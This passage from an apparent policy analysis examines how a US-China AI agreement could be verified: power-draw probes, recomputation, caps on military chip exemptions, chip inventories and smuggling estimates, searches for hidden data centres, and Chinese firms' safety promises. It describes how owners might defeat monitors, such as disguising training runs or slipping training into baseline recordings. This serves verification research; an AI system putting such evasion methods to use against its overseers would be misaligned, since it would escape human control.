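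A zero-knowledge proof would avoid recomputation. It shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. But Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 23 days of preparation and another 18 days to prove.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to recognise training from the electricity a chip uses. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software distinguished training, running a model and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

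They then disguised the training in four ways. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed ordinary use of the model with brief updates to a small part of it. The software detected this 48 to 88 per cent of the time when the disguise was new to it, and at least 98 per cent of the time once they added a rule to detect the dip in power during each update. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, and at the upper end a forbidden run would take more than three times as long.

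The outside probe was important. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead used readings from the chip's own software and caught a similar disguise only 43 per cent of the time. An owner who controls that software could also forge the readings.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the permitted work on one H200 and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching software to recognise training. The system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among that work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

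One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, 40,000 chips would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour, too many for inspectors to investigate individually. Because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips, inspectors could look for alarms on that many at once and use them to decide which records to recompute.

The method uses recordings of permitted work to set its alarm level, so training hidden in those recordings can weaken it. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings, the system missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An owner who knew when the inspectors were recording could try to defeat the system by running training during that time.

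Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computing took place, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show. The energy used by an operation depends on the voltage, the number format and even the values being multiplied, all of which the owner controls. An owner can do the declared work efficiently and spend the energy saved on secret work. The energy limit on that secret work is

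hidden operations ≤ [(*r*ₕ − *r*ₗ) × declared operations + Δ*E*] / *r*ₛ

Here *r*ₕ and *r*ₗ are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, *r*ₛ is the least energy a secret operation could use, and Δ*E* is the uncertainty about energy used for cooling and other overheads. The secret work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Using a power meter on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster number format. They also found a schedule that would hide at least 41 per cent. When the inspector could rerun the declared work under known conditions, the most that could go undetected fell to 5.9 per cent. A power meter is therefore of limited use for detecting hidden work unless inspectors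 can also rerun the declared work.

Engineers are now combining these methods. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the company is building a pilot that uses network taps and Karvonen and colleagues' method on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) analyses power readings for a whole data centre, but the readings are simulated. The five-year estimate by Harack and colleagues seems reasonable, because the individual methods work on a small scale but nobody has yet shown that they work together on tens of thousands of chips owned by a hostile state.

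### How large a military exemption can be

If inspectors stay out of the army's hall, they have to assume that all 10,000 of its chips are being used for a hidden training run. Those chips can do about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take nine and a half months, compared with 58 days using the whole site.

Negotiators can work backwards from the warning they want. If the threshold is *C*, each chip performs *r* operations a second and the other side wants *t* seconds of warning, the largest safe exemption is

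*N* = *C* / (*r* × *t*)

For a threshold of 10²⁶ and a year's warning, that comes to about 7,900 of the chips in the example.

The speed in the example is roughly what an Nvidia H100 or H200 achieves at 40 per cent of its peak. The same assumption gives very different results for other chips:

| Chip | Useful operations a second | 10²⁶ on 10,000 sealed chips | 10²⁶ on all 50,000 | Largest exemption for a year's warning |
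|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 years | 185 days | 25,000 chips |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 362 days | 72 days | 9,900 chips |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 289 days | 58 days | 7,900 chips |
| Nvidia B200, 16-bit numbers | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 129 days | 26 days | 3,500 chips |
| Nvidia B200, 8-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 64 days | 13 days | 1,800 chips |

An army that replaced its H100s with the same number of B200s could cut the time for a forbidden run from more than nine months to about two. A cap on the exemption should therefore limit total computing speed, and inspectors should check the type of chip as well as the number. The treaty would also have to specify how to count operations on 8-bit numbers, which developers already use for some training despite their lower precision.

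The cap has to apply to the whole country, because ten data centres, each with a modest hall of 10,000 sealed H100s, could together finish the run in 29 days. The distance between the halls would offer little protection if developers can spread training over many sites, as Harack and colleagues assume.

Gaps in monitoring the commercial chips add to the capacity that the exemption already keeps from inspectors. Suppose inspectors had only power meters, and the owner could hide work equal to 41 per cent of the commercial capacity, as in the A100 tests. Together with the army's chips, the hidden capacity would equal 26,400 chips, enough to finish the run in about 110 days. If recomputation reduced the hidden share to 5.9 per cent, the run would take about 234 days. Better monitoring of the commercial halls would therefore more than double the warning time, even if the army's hall stayed closed.

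Another option is to limit how the army's chips are connected. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could run a finished model and send out text, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model jointly with other groups. Working alone, a group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

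This is probably the most promising arrangement for a sealed hall, because inspectors would check cables and switches without seeing any code. But they would need regular physical access, and the limits would have to tighten if developers found ways to train with less communication. The arrangement also would not stop the army from adapting existing models.

### Chips that neither side trusts

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator mentioned that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

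Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, describe the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require advanced American chips to verify their location to prevent smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what. They think all of these checks are possible within about a year and could also help monitor future international agreements. China might reasonably see location verification as a way for Washington to find the PLA's computers.

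A signed statement from an American chip in an American data centre would do little to reassure Beijing, and Washington would have as little reason to accept one from a Huawei chip in China. Inspectors cannot resolve this by opening a chip because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary, who might substitute a component during packaging or alter the silicon itself.

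Their gateway therefore needs no processor that both sides trust. Each government uses its own processors to check the other's, and the shared parts are simple optical components that both can examine. Harack and colleagues would also let the two countries jointly make monitoring devices using older manufacturing methods, since a network tap does not need the latest chips. These designs considerably reduce the problem of trust, but guards and inspections must still ensure that nobody swaps the equipment after installation.

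A more ambitious idea is to have the chips enforce the rules. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour putting a secure processor beside each AI chip to block forbidden work, and several countries would have to approve any change to the rules. Related proposals would require several parties to authorise a large training run before it could start, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no prototype exists. Neither the PLA nor the Pentagon is likely to let its rival help decide whether its computers can run, so monitoring devices that only record would be easier to accept.

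### What an army might accept

Armies have good technical reasons to refuse even probes that read physical signals from chips. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used such signals to recover a model's structure and weights. A probe installed to detect training could therefore help steal the model. Another difficulty with Kimpson's method is that inspectors would first have to record the army's permitted work on its own chips.

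Delaying access could make it less dangerous. An army could commit to its records now and let the neutral data centre examine them months later, once the operational details were out of date. Harack and colleagues treat the length of the delay as something governments would have to negotiate. In the example, the sealed chips need nine and a half months for a forbidden run, so a three-month delay would leave time to respond, but B200s using 8-bit numbers would finish the run before the check began.

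Harack and colleagues also suggest research on data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors could examine a container and fit monitoring devices, and the army could then move it to a secret location. The secrecy would protect the data centre from attack, but the devices would have to report without revealing its location.

False alarms would be especially troublesome around military computers. Cankaya observes that a hash may fail to match because someone cheated, because the checking software erred or because a cosmic ray altered one bit of memory. Monitoring will not deter anyone if the owner can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if the other side treats every mismatch as cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to follow until they find the cause. At a mixed site, the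 later steps could take inspectors into the army's hall, so the army would have to accept that possibility before it signed.

Fujimoto and Benz would focus on military AI from the start. They argue that this may be more workable than monitoring all frontier computing, which would raise concerns about innovation, privacy and economic competition. It would also be easier for companies. But it requires knowing which computing is military, which fusion makes hard to establish, and it requires access to the places that governments guard most closely. Both armies would have to concede less under an agreement that monitored the commercial halls thoroughly and put a tight cap on the military ones.

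### Capability without a large training run

Even a perfectly verified FLOP threshold limits only one route to more capable AI. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that researchers do not fully understand how training compute affects a model's performance. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a state would need to make enough uranium for a bomb, but an AI inspector who knows the size of a training run cannot predict the model's capabilities with similar confidence.

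Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less restrictive every year. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and the army's 10,000 H100s could train it in 32 days. The exemption would then be large enough to train the kind of model the treaty was meant to control. Governments could lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would bring more ordinary commercial work under inspection.

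Developers can also improve a finished model with further training, or give it more computing time for each answer. An owner could run thousands of copies of a permitted model in a sealed hall, for cyber operations or to help design its successor. None of this requires a training run above the threshold.

For these reasons, Cankaya doubts that total FLOP, or the split between training and running models, reveals enough to check compliance with more detailed rules, such as those that allow only approved models or ban certain uses. Inspectors would need evidence about each piece of work, which the hashes and random samples could in principle provide. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish verifying a technical rule from choosing one that reduces the danger. Inspectors might prove that every run stayed below 10²⁶ operations even as the models became more dangerous.

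The limits on dangerous research that Scher and colleagues propose would address better algorithms more directly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states might check such limits, and acknowledges that this kind of work could also guide evaders. Research leaves less physical evidence than a frontier training run because a small team can test many ideas on a modest number of chips. Inspectors would have to rely more on interviews and whistleblowers, which are least likely to work in a military laboratory.

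## Finding data centres and chips that were never declared

Even if inspectors could verify every declared data centre, they would still miss a training run in an undeclared one, much as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme. Military-civil fusion gives China more places to hide such a data centre. The PLA could put a secret cluster on a closed base, or a civilian company could buy the chips and house them for the PLA.

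Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect forbidden data centres or training runs, and group them by whose cooperation they need:

| Cooperation needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| None from the suspected country | Satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
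| Access from the suspected country | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Rules for chip makers | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden use |

Inspectors cannot ask to enter a data centre they do not know about, so a search has to start with methods that need no permission. Chips that transmit data about themselves would help later, but only if manufacturers had built in the necessary features.

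### A secret cluster of 100,000 chips

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1 kilowatt in practice, including its share of the server's power. Cooling adds between 30 and 110 per cent. If it adds 40 per cent, each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, and a cluster of 100,000 chips draws about 140 megawatts day and night.

That is enough electricity for about 117,000 average American homes. Parshall finds only about fifty industrial sites in the United States, other than data centres and cryptocurrency mines, that use an average of 150 megawatts or more. They are in industries such as oil refining, steel and chip-making. An aluminium smelter that used as much power as the cluster would make roughly 90,000 tonnes of metal a year. Few military bases need nearly that much electricity, so a base that housed the cluster would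 probably need new power lines or its own power station.

Smaller clusters are harder to find, but they take longer to complete a forbidden run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what data centres of different sizes look like from above. The run times are based on the same assumed speed per chip as the earlier examples.

| Chips | Power with cooling | Time to do 10²⁶ operations | Appearance from above |
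|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | Very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 289 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 8 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts if the owner has not tried to hide them. In the test they rely on, software recognised every data centre above that size in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study with public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the owner does try to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

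### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and several can increasingly work together as one, whereas only a few companies can make the chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors recorded every new chip at the factory and followed it to a declared site, they would need to search for hidden data centres only when the agreement began.

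The accounts would resemble those for plutonium:

missing chips = opening stock + production + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − losses − declared chips

Outsiders have to estimate almost every item for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the size of the country's chip stock an unanswered question and approaches it by adding up the chips China has obtained and, separately, by working out how many it needs to train and run its known models. A secret military cluster would add to the supply but not to the visible demand, so a large gap between the two results would be a reason to look harder.

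The best recent estimate of chip smuggling into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal in computing power to one H100. Its figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smugglers had probably brought in another 660,000, about a third of the total, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

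Suppose China then declared 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Leaving out losses and exports, the result depends almost entirely on the smuggling estimate:

| Smuggled chips | Total in China | Missing from the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.49 million | None |
| 660,000 | 1.86 million | 160,000 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 1.1 million |

The same declaration could be complete or omit enough chips for eleven clusters of 100,000. Inspectors would need to know the total stock of 1.86 million chips to within about 5 per cent to rule out even one such cluster, and to within about half a per cent to rule out 10,000 undeclared chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its ownership data that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

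Losses would add to the uncertainty. If Chinese owners reported that 5 per cent of their chips had failed, the inventory would shrink by another 93,000, and inspectors would want to see the broken chips.

Chinese inspectors would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million chips. If American owners had 14 million of them, an error of 1 per cent could hide 140,000.

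### Smuggled and rented chips

*Diversion and resale* bases its figure on two estimates. The first is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, based on indictments and news reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, with allowances for undetected cases and false allegations. The second is about 700,000, based on the number of dealers in China and the amounts they sell. It is somewhat reassuring that the estimates are close, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI thinks the public cases could represent anything from 10 to 80 per cent of diverted chips.

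In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In another case, chip accounting raised a suspicion but did not settle it. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 went.

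Physical checks can fail too. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee describes smugglers who learned of a visit in advance and deceived the inspectors. Inspectors would therefore need to arrive at short notice and examine the chips as well as the paperwork.

An agreement might make smuggled chips harder to count. Selling them is legal in China, so dealers advertise and journalists can interview them. If Beijing banned the trade, dealers would have to hide. Beijing might also hesitate to declare chips imported in breach of American law, because the list could expose the people who supplied them. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips that China declared by a certain date.

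Fusion makes purchase records less informative about who uses the chips, though it does not change the national total of chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs and bank records for purchases that the known data centres do not explain. At the prices in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), 100,000 H100s with their servers and networks would cost about $5 billion, more than nine times the value of all the priced PLA contracts for AI that McFaul and colleagues found over two years. The PLA would struggle to disguise such a purchase if it bought the chips itself, but a large cloud company could include them in an ordinary expansion.

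Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and a count of chips inside China would miss them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asian data centres, and that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 Nvidia B200s from a cloud company in Japan for $1.2 billion. Such deals are generally legal under American rules. At the 16-bit speed assumed earlier, 15,000 B200s could do 10²⁶ operations in about 86 days. A foreign data centre would be a risky place for secret military work, because its owner controls the building and knows who is paying. But an agreement would need the host countries' help to measure how much computing Chinese customers do there.

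### What Chinese factories change

American records are of little use for counting Chinese chips. Epoch AI can estimate Nvidia's sales from the company's published revenue, but it relies on outside analysts for Huawei's output. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

Chinese chip production is growing, but imports could still exceed it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that American policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the likely Chinese output of comparable chips in 2026. Actual deliveries could be much lower. If Chinese factories replaced those imports, the United States would lose its best source of information about China's total chip supply.

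Giving inspectors access to the factories would help a great deal. Suppose a plant processes 20,000 silicon wafers a year, each with room for 60 AI chips. If 40 per cent of the chips work, the plant produces 480,000 usable chips, and if 50 per cent work, it produces 600,000. An outsider who knew the number of wafers but not the success rate could be wrong by 120,000 chips, more than the whole secret cluster contains. Inspectors inside the plant could count the finished chips and record each one before it left. They could also compare the total with deliveries of the special memory that AI chips need.

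China would have reasons to refuse. Washington could learn from the success rate how well its export controls were working, and China would have other secrets to protect at a plant that also made military chips. A second, undeclared factory is less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think plants for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret, although this could change if less advanced chips became good enough.

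The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has proposed an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. Under the plan, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, says the plan would track 98.5 per cent of chips. At today's world total, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips. If one country held a third of those in a single place, it would have a secret cluster as large as the one in the example.

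Factory inspections would also not show how many chips China already had when the inspections began. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, discusses declaring the existing stock in stages. States might declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following thirty days. Intelligence agencies could then check the biggest sites first, but Scher and colleagues warn that the delay would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

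### Electricity, cooling and construction

A government that trusts its electricity meters can use them to find small clusters of chips. Parshall calculates that sixteen H100s, with fairly heavy cooling, use about 26 kilowatts, as much as twenty American homes. The chips also run all night, when most businesses use much less electricity. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had nearly constant demand. The Canadian utility BC Hydro searched for illegal cannabis farms by comparing the electricity it sent down each line with the amount recorded on customers' meters. Each farm used roughly as much power as sixteen H100s, and the utility eventually cut electricity theft by more than 80 per cent.

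A cluster is harder to find if it shares a meter with a much larger user. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the cluster, or the extra demand would be noticeable. The 140-megawatt cluster would need a host that used at least 700 megawatts, and very few factories use that much. A large commercial data centre is a better cover because its demand is already high and constant, and big cooling plants look normal there. To find an undeclared hall on such a campus, inspectors would have to compare the electricity entering the site with what the declared halls use.

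Parshall's method depends on accurate data. State companies run almost all of China's grid, and a government hiding a cluster could falsify their records. A foreign state would have to steal the data or persuade China to accept foreign meters. A closed base could also generate its own electricity, which Parshall doesn't analyse. Meters would therefore be most useful for finding a cluster that a private company had hidden from its own government, and least useful for one on a military site.

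Satellites avoid this problem because they can photograph a base without its owner's consent. Parshall's figures, scaled up, suggest that the cluster in the example would need about 25,000 square metres for its chips and cooling. It would also need a heavy-duty electricity supply. Analysts could watch the construction, although there would be less to see if the owner converted an existing factory. A civilian company would also leave planning permits and business records, but an army can keep its building plans secret.

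Fusion matters less once analysts spot a data centre, because they only have to check whether it is on the list of declared sites. But they would need a good list to start with, and public ones are far from complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected more than 500 systems from public data and estimated that these were 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps AI data centres in China and examines the organisations involved in them, but no public map can show that the buildings it leaves out contain no chips.

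### People who know

A cluster of 100,000 chips would be hard to run without many people knowing about it. Parshall assumes that every sixteen chips need about one repair a year. At that rate, technicians would make about 6,250 repairs a year, or seventeen a day. Electricians, network engineers, guards and the researchers training the model would also know something about the site. A single informant could reveal a site that was too small or too well hidden for satellites to find.

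Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards, legal protection and anonymous ways to report for whistleblowers. They cite an American programme that pays people who expose financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people received $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank settled the case in 2016 for $415 million.

Reporting a secret military cluster in China would be far more dangerous. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, and the most serious spying offences can carry the death penalty. An American who told Chinese inspectors about a classified cluster could also go to prison for many years. An agreement could require both countries to make such reports legal, but Chinese employees would have to believe the security services would respect the new rule.

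Regular interviews might be safer. Wasil and colleagues suggest them because a government can stop its employees from contacting inspectors. If inspectors spoke to everyone at a site, the authorities would also find it harder to tell who had revealed something. But inspectors can only interview people they know about, and a state could leave the staff of a secret cluster off the list.

Hiding a data centre behind a civilian company makes the chips easier to buy than hiding it on a closed military base, but more people might reveal the secret. A company has suppliers, customers and former employees, some of whom travel or move abroad, whereas an army can select its staff and keep them on the base.

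Researchers can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Analysts could watch for leading AI researchers who stop publishing or leave their jobs without explanation. Fusing civilian and military AI makes this clue less reliable, because a company's engineers could work on a military model without changing employers.

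### Many small sites

A state could also divide one training run among sites that satellites would probably miss. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips, each drawing about 7 megawatts, might carry out a large run together. Twenty such groups would equal the secret cluster. Even if slow connections between the sites wasted half their work, the twenty groups would do 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

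Researchers disagree about how far a developer could take this. Rahman estimated that a developer would need about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware to do 10²⁶ operations within two years, if each site had only sixteen H100-equivalents and an ordinary home internet connection. The resulting model would be only about as good as one trained in one place with a fifth as much computing. Parshall revised Rahman's simulator, assumed a connection ten times faster, and estimated 124 to 298 sites. Both estimates extrapolate from much smaller experiments, so neither is reliable yet.

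Inspectors need to find only one small site to become suspicious. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American businesses use enough electricity to conceal sixteen chips. If 131 of them were hiding that many, about 2,650 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within two years. By comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. However, the calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise the chips. Rahman adds that they might not be able to prove that one site belonged to a larger training run.

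It also assumes that inspectors can go anywhere. China would have to let foreign inspectors visit thousands of its businesses, and the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors do the same. If either country exempted its military bases, it could put all its small sites there, where visits to businesses would not find them.

Finding undeclared sites will probably get harder. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous models come to need less computing power, the search for hidden sites will fail before other parts of verification do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if methods for training across many sites keep improving, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs by physical means within a decade.

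Searchers may also have less time as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development in which both countries keep adding chips. In its example, a rival that starts six months behind would need a year to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated from the start of the pause. If it waited two years, it would need less than six months, because it would have many more chips. The example assumes the rival cheats at full speed, which would be hard to do in secret. A small hidden cluster would take longer.

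Even so, two years may be too long to spend finding a secret network. If the other side needed six months to respond to a two-year training run, inspectors would have to find a site within the first eighteen months. In Parshall's example, that would take about 3,500 random inspections a year instead of 2,650.

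## Whether AI companies' safety promises hold when the army is a customer

AI companies in both countries have made safety promises that do not involve letting foreign inspectors into their data centres. The main Chinese ones are the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, drafted the text and published it through an industry alliance. By January 2026 there were 22 signatories, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on how companies manage AI safety.

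### What the companies promised

In July 2025 CAICT and several partners launched an expanded version, which Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) reproduces in Chinese and English. It contains seven promises:

- Set up a safety team, name the person in charge, and manage risks throughout a model's life.
- Have specialists attack each model to find its weaknesses ("red-teaming") before releasing or updating it.
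- Protect training data and customers' data.
- Secure the hardware and software on which AI systems run.
- Publish each model's abilities, limits and risks.
- Study frontier risks and prevent abuse in high-risk settings.
- Cooperate internationally and help spread AI skills.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared the original version with the commitments that sixteen companies, most of them Western, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The wording on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams was similar and sometimes identical. Zhipu was the only Chinese laboratory to sign in Seoul, but MLex (2025) reported that others, including MiniMax, had joined by February 2025.

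The largest difference is over when to stop. In Seoul, companies promised to define which risks they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The Chinese signatories promise to set "risk baselines" but do not promise to halt anything. A rival could therefore show that a Seoul signatory had broken its word if the company crossed its own published threshold and kept developing or deploying the model. Most of the Chinese promises have no equivalent test.

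"Safety" also has a broader meaning in China. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, says that ten of the seventeen original signatories contributed to a national standard for generative AI. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model could score well on such a test partly by refusing to discuss democracy in Taiwan, but that wouldn't show whether it would help someone build a weapon.

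Outsiders can check some of the promises much more easily than others:

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's abilities and limits | The published description | Anything the company knew and left out |
| Test each model before release | Published results, which others can repeat if the weights are public | When the company ran the tests, and on which version |
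| Set up a safety team | Names, job titles, perhaps interviews | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Protect data and infrastructure | Breaches that become public | Almost everything else |
| Prevent abuse in high-risk settings | Published research | Which customers the company has turned away |

### What they have delivered

In July 2025, eighteen companies published 43 examples of their safety practices on a CAICT website, including the structure of their safety teams, their red-teaming methods and their emergency plans. The companies chose what to disclose, and CAICT's report treats checking the disclosures' accuracy as future work.

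It is unclear whether DeepSeek took part in the 2025 round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists it as a signatory of the framework "last updated" in July 2025, though the listing may refer to its signature on the original version.

The Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, promised to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers found that none had fulfilled its commitments, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. In June 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had still not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. All five American companies in its index had published one. An earlier edition, the institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments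 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), shows that some of the evidence that they had put these frameworks into practice came from their own survey answers.

Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulation, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of this year's AI conference in Shanghai. Several people there argued that American chip restrictions make safety worse by leaving laboratories with less computing power for testing.

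The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the most detailed Chinese framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. They also published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as strategic deception and help with weapons. This work is good evidence that some Chinese researchers take frontier risks seriously, but the laboratory cannot commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to the framework.

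CAICT has itself tested fifteen open models that write computer code, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes.

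A state-linked institute that publishes such unflattering results is doing more than protecting its national champions. However, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that most of the results are anonymous. Both high-risk models could be DeepSeek's, or neither could, so the ratings don't show whether a particular company kept its promise.

### Who could audit a Chinese laboratory

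China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Launched in February 2025, it brings together existing institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear set up to test models independently. According to AI Frontiers, it had no staff or budget of its own. Its members would therefore have to carry out any audit.

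CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have the technical skill to test DeepSeek's models, but neither can order the company to give them access. The Cyberspace Administration of China has more power, since companies must file their public models with it before launch, but its main concern is content. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in both countries the specialists who can test frontier models often lack authority and don't work for those who have it.

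An auditor's own military ties also matter. China's industry ministry oversees both CAICT and the agency that manages the country's defence industry. Another member of the association, the industrial research centre CCID, has an arm that tests military products and helps to commercialise what it calls military-civilian innovation. In March 2025 the United States put a third member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, usually a sign that officials suspect military links.

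CAICT's test results can still be accurate, because an institute can measure how often a model writes malware whatever its ministry's other duties are. Its independence would matter more if it were checking whether a laboratory had built something for the PLA. A Chinese auditor who discovered secret intelligence work would be legally required to keep quiet about it, so a clean report would be weak evidence that there was no such work.

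### What the promises leave out

The seven Chinese promises don't mention the military. The companies promise to test models before "release or update", and they list industry, education, healthcare, finance and law as areas for special attention. A company could argue that a version it adapts for the PLA and delivers on a disk is not a release. The promise to prevent abuse in high-risk settings might cover weapons, but a government that buys a model for its army does not regard military use as abuse.

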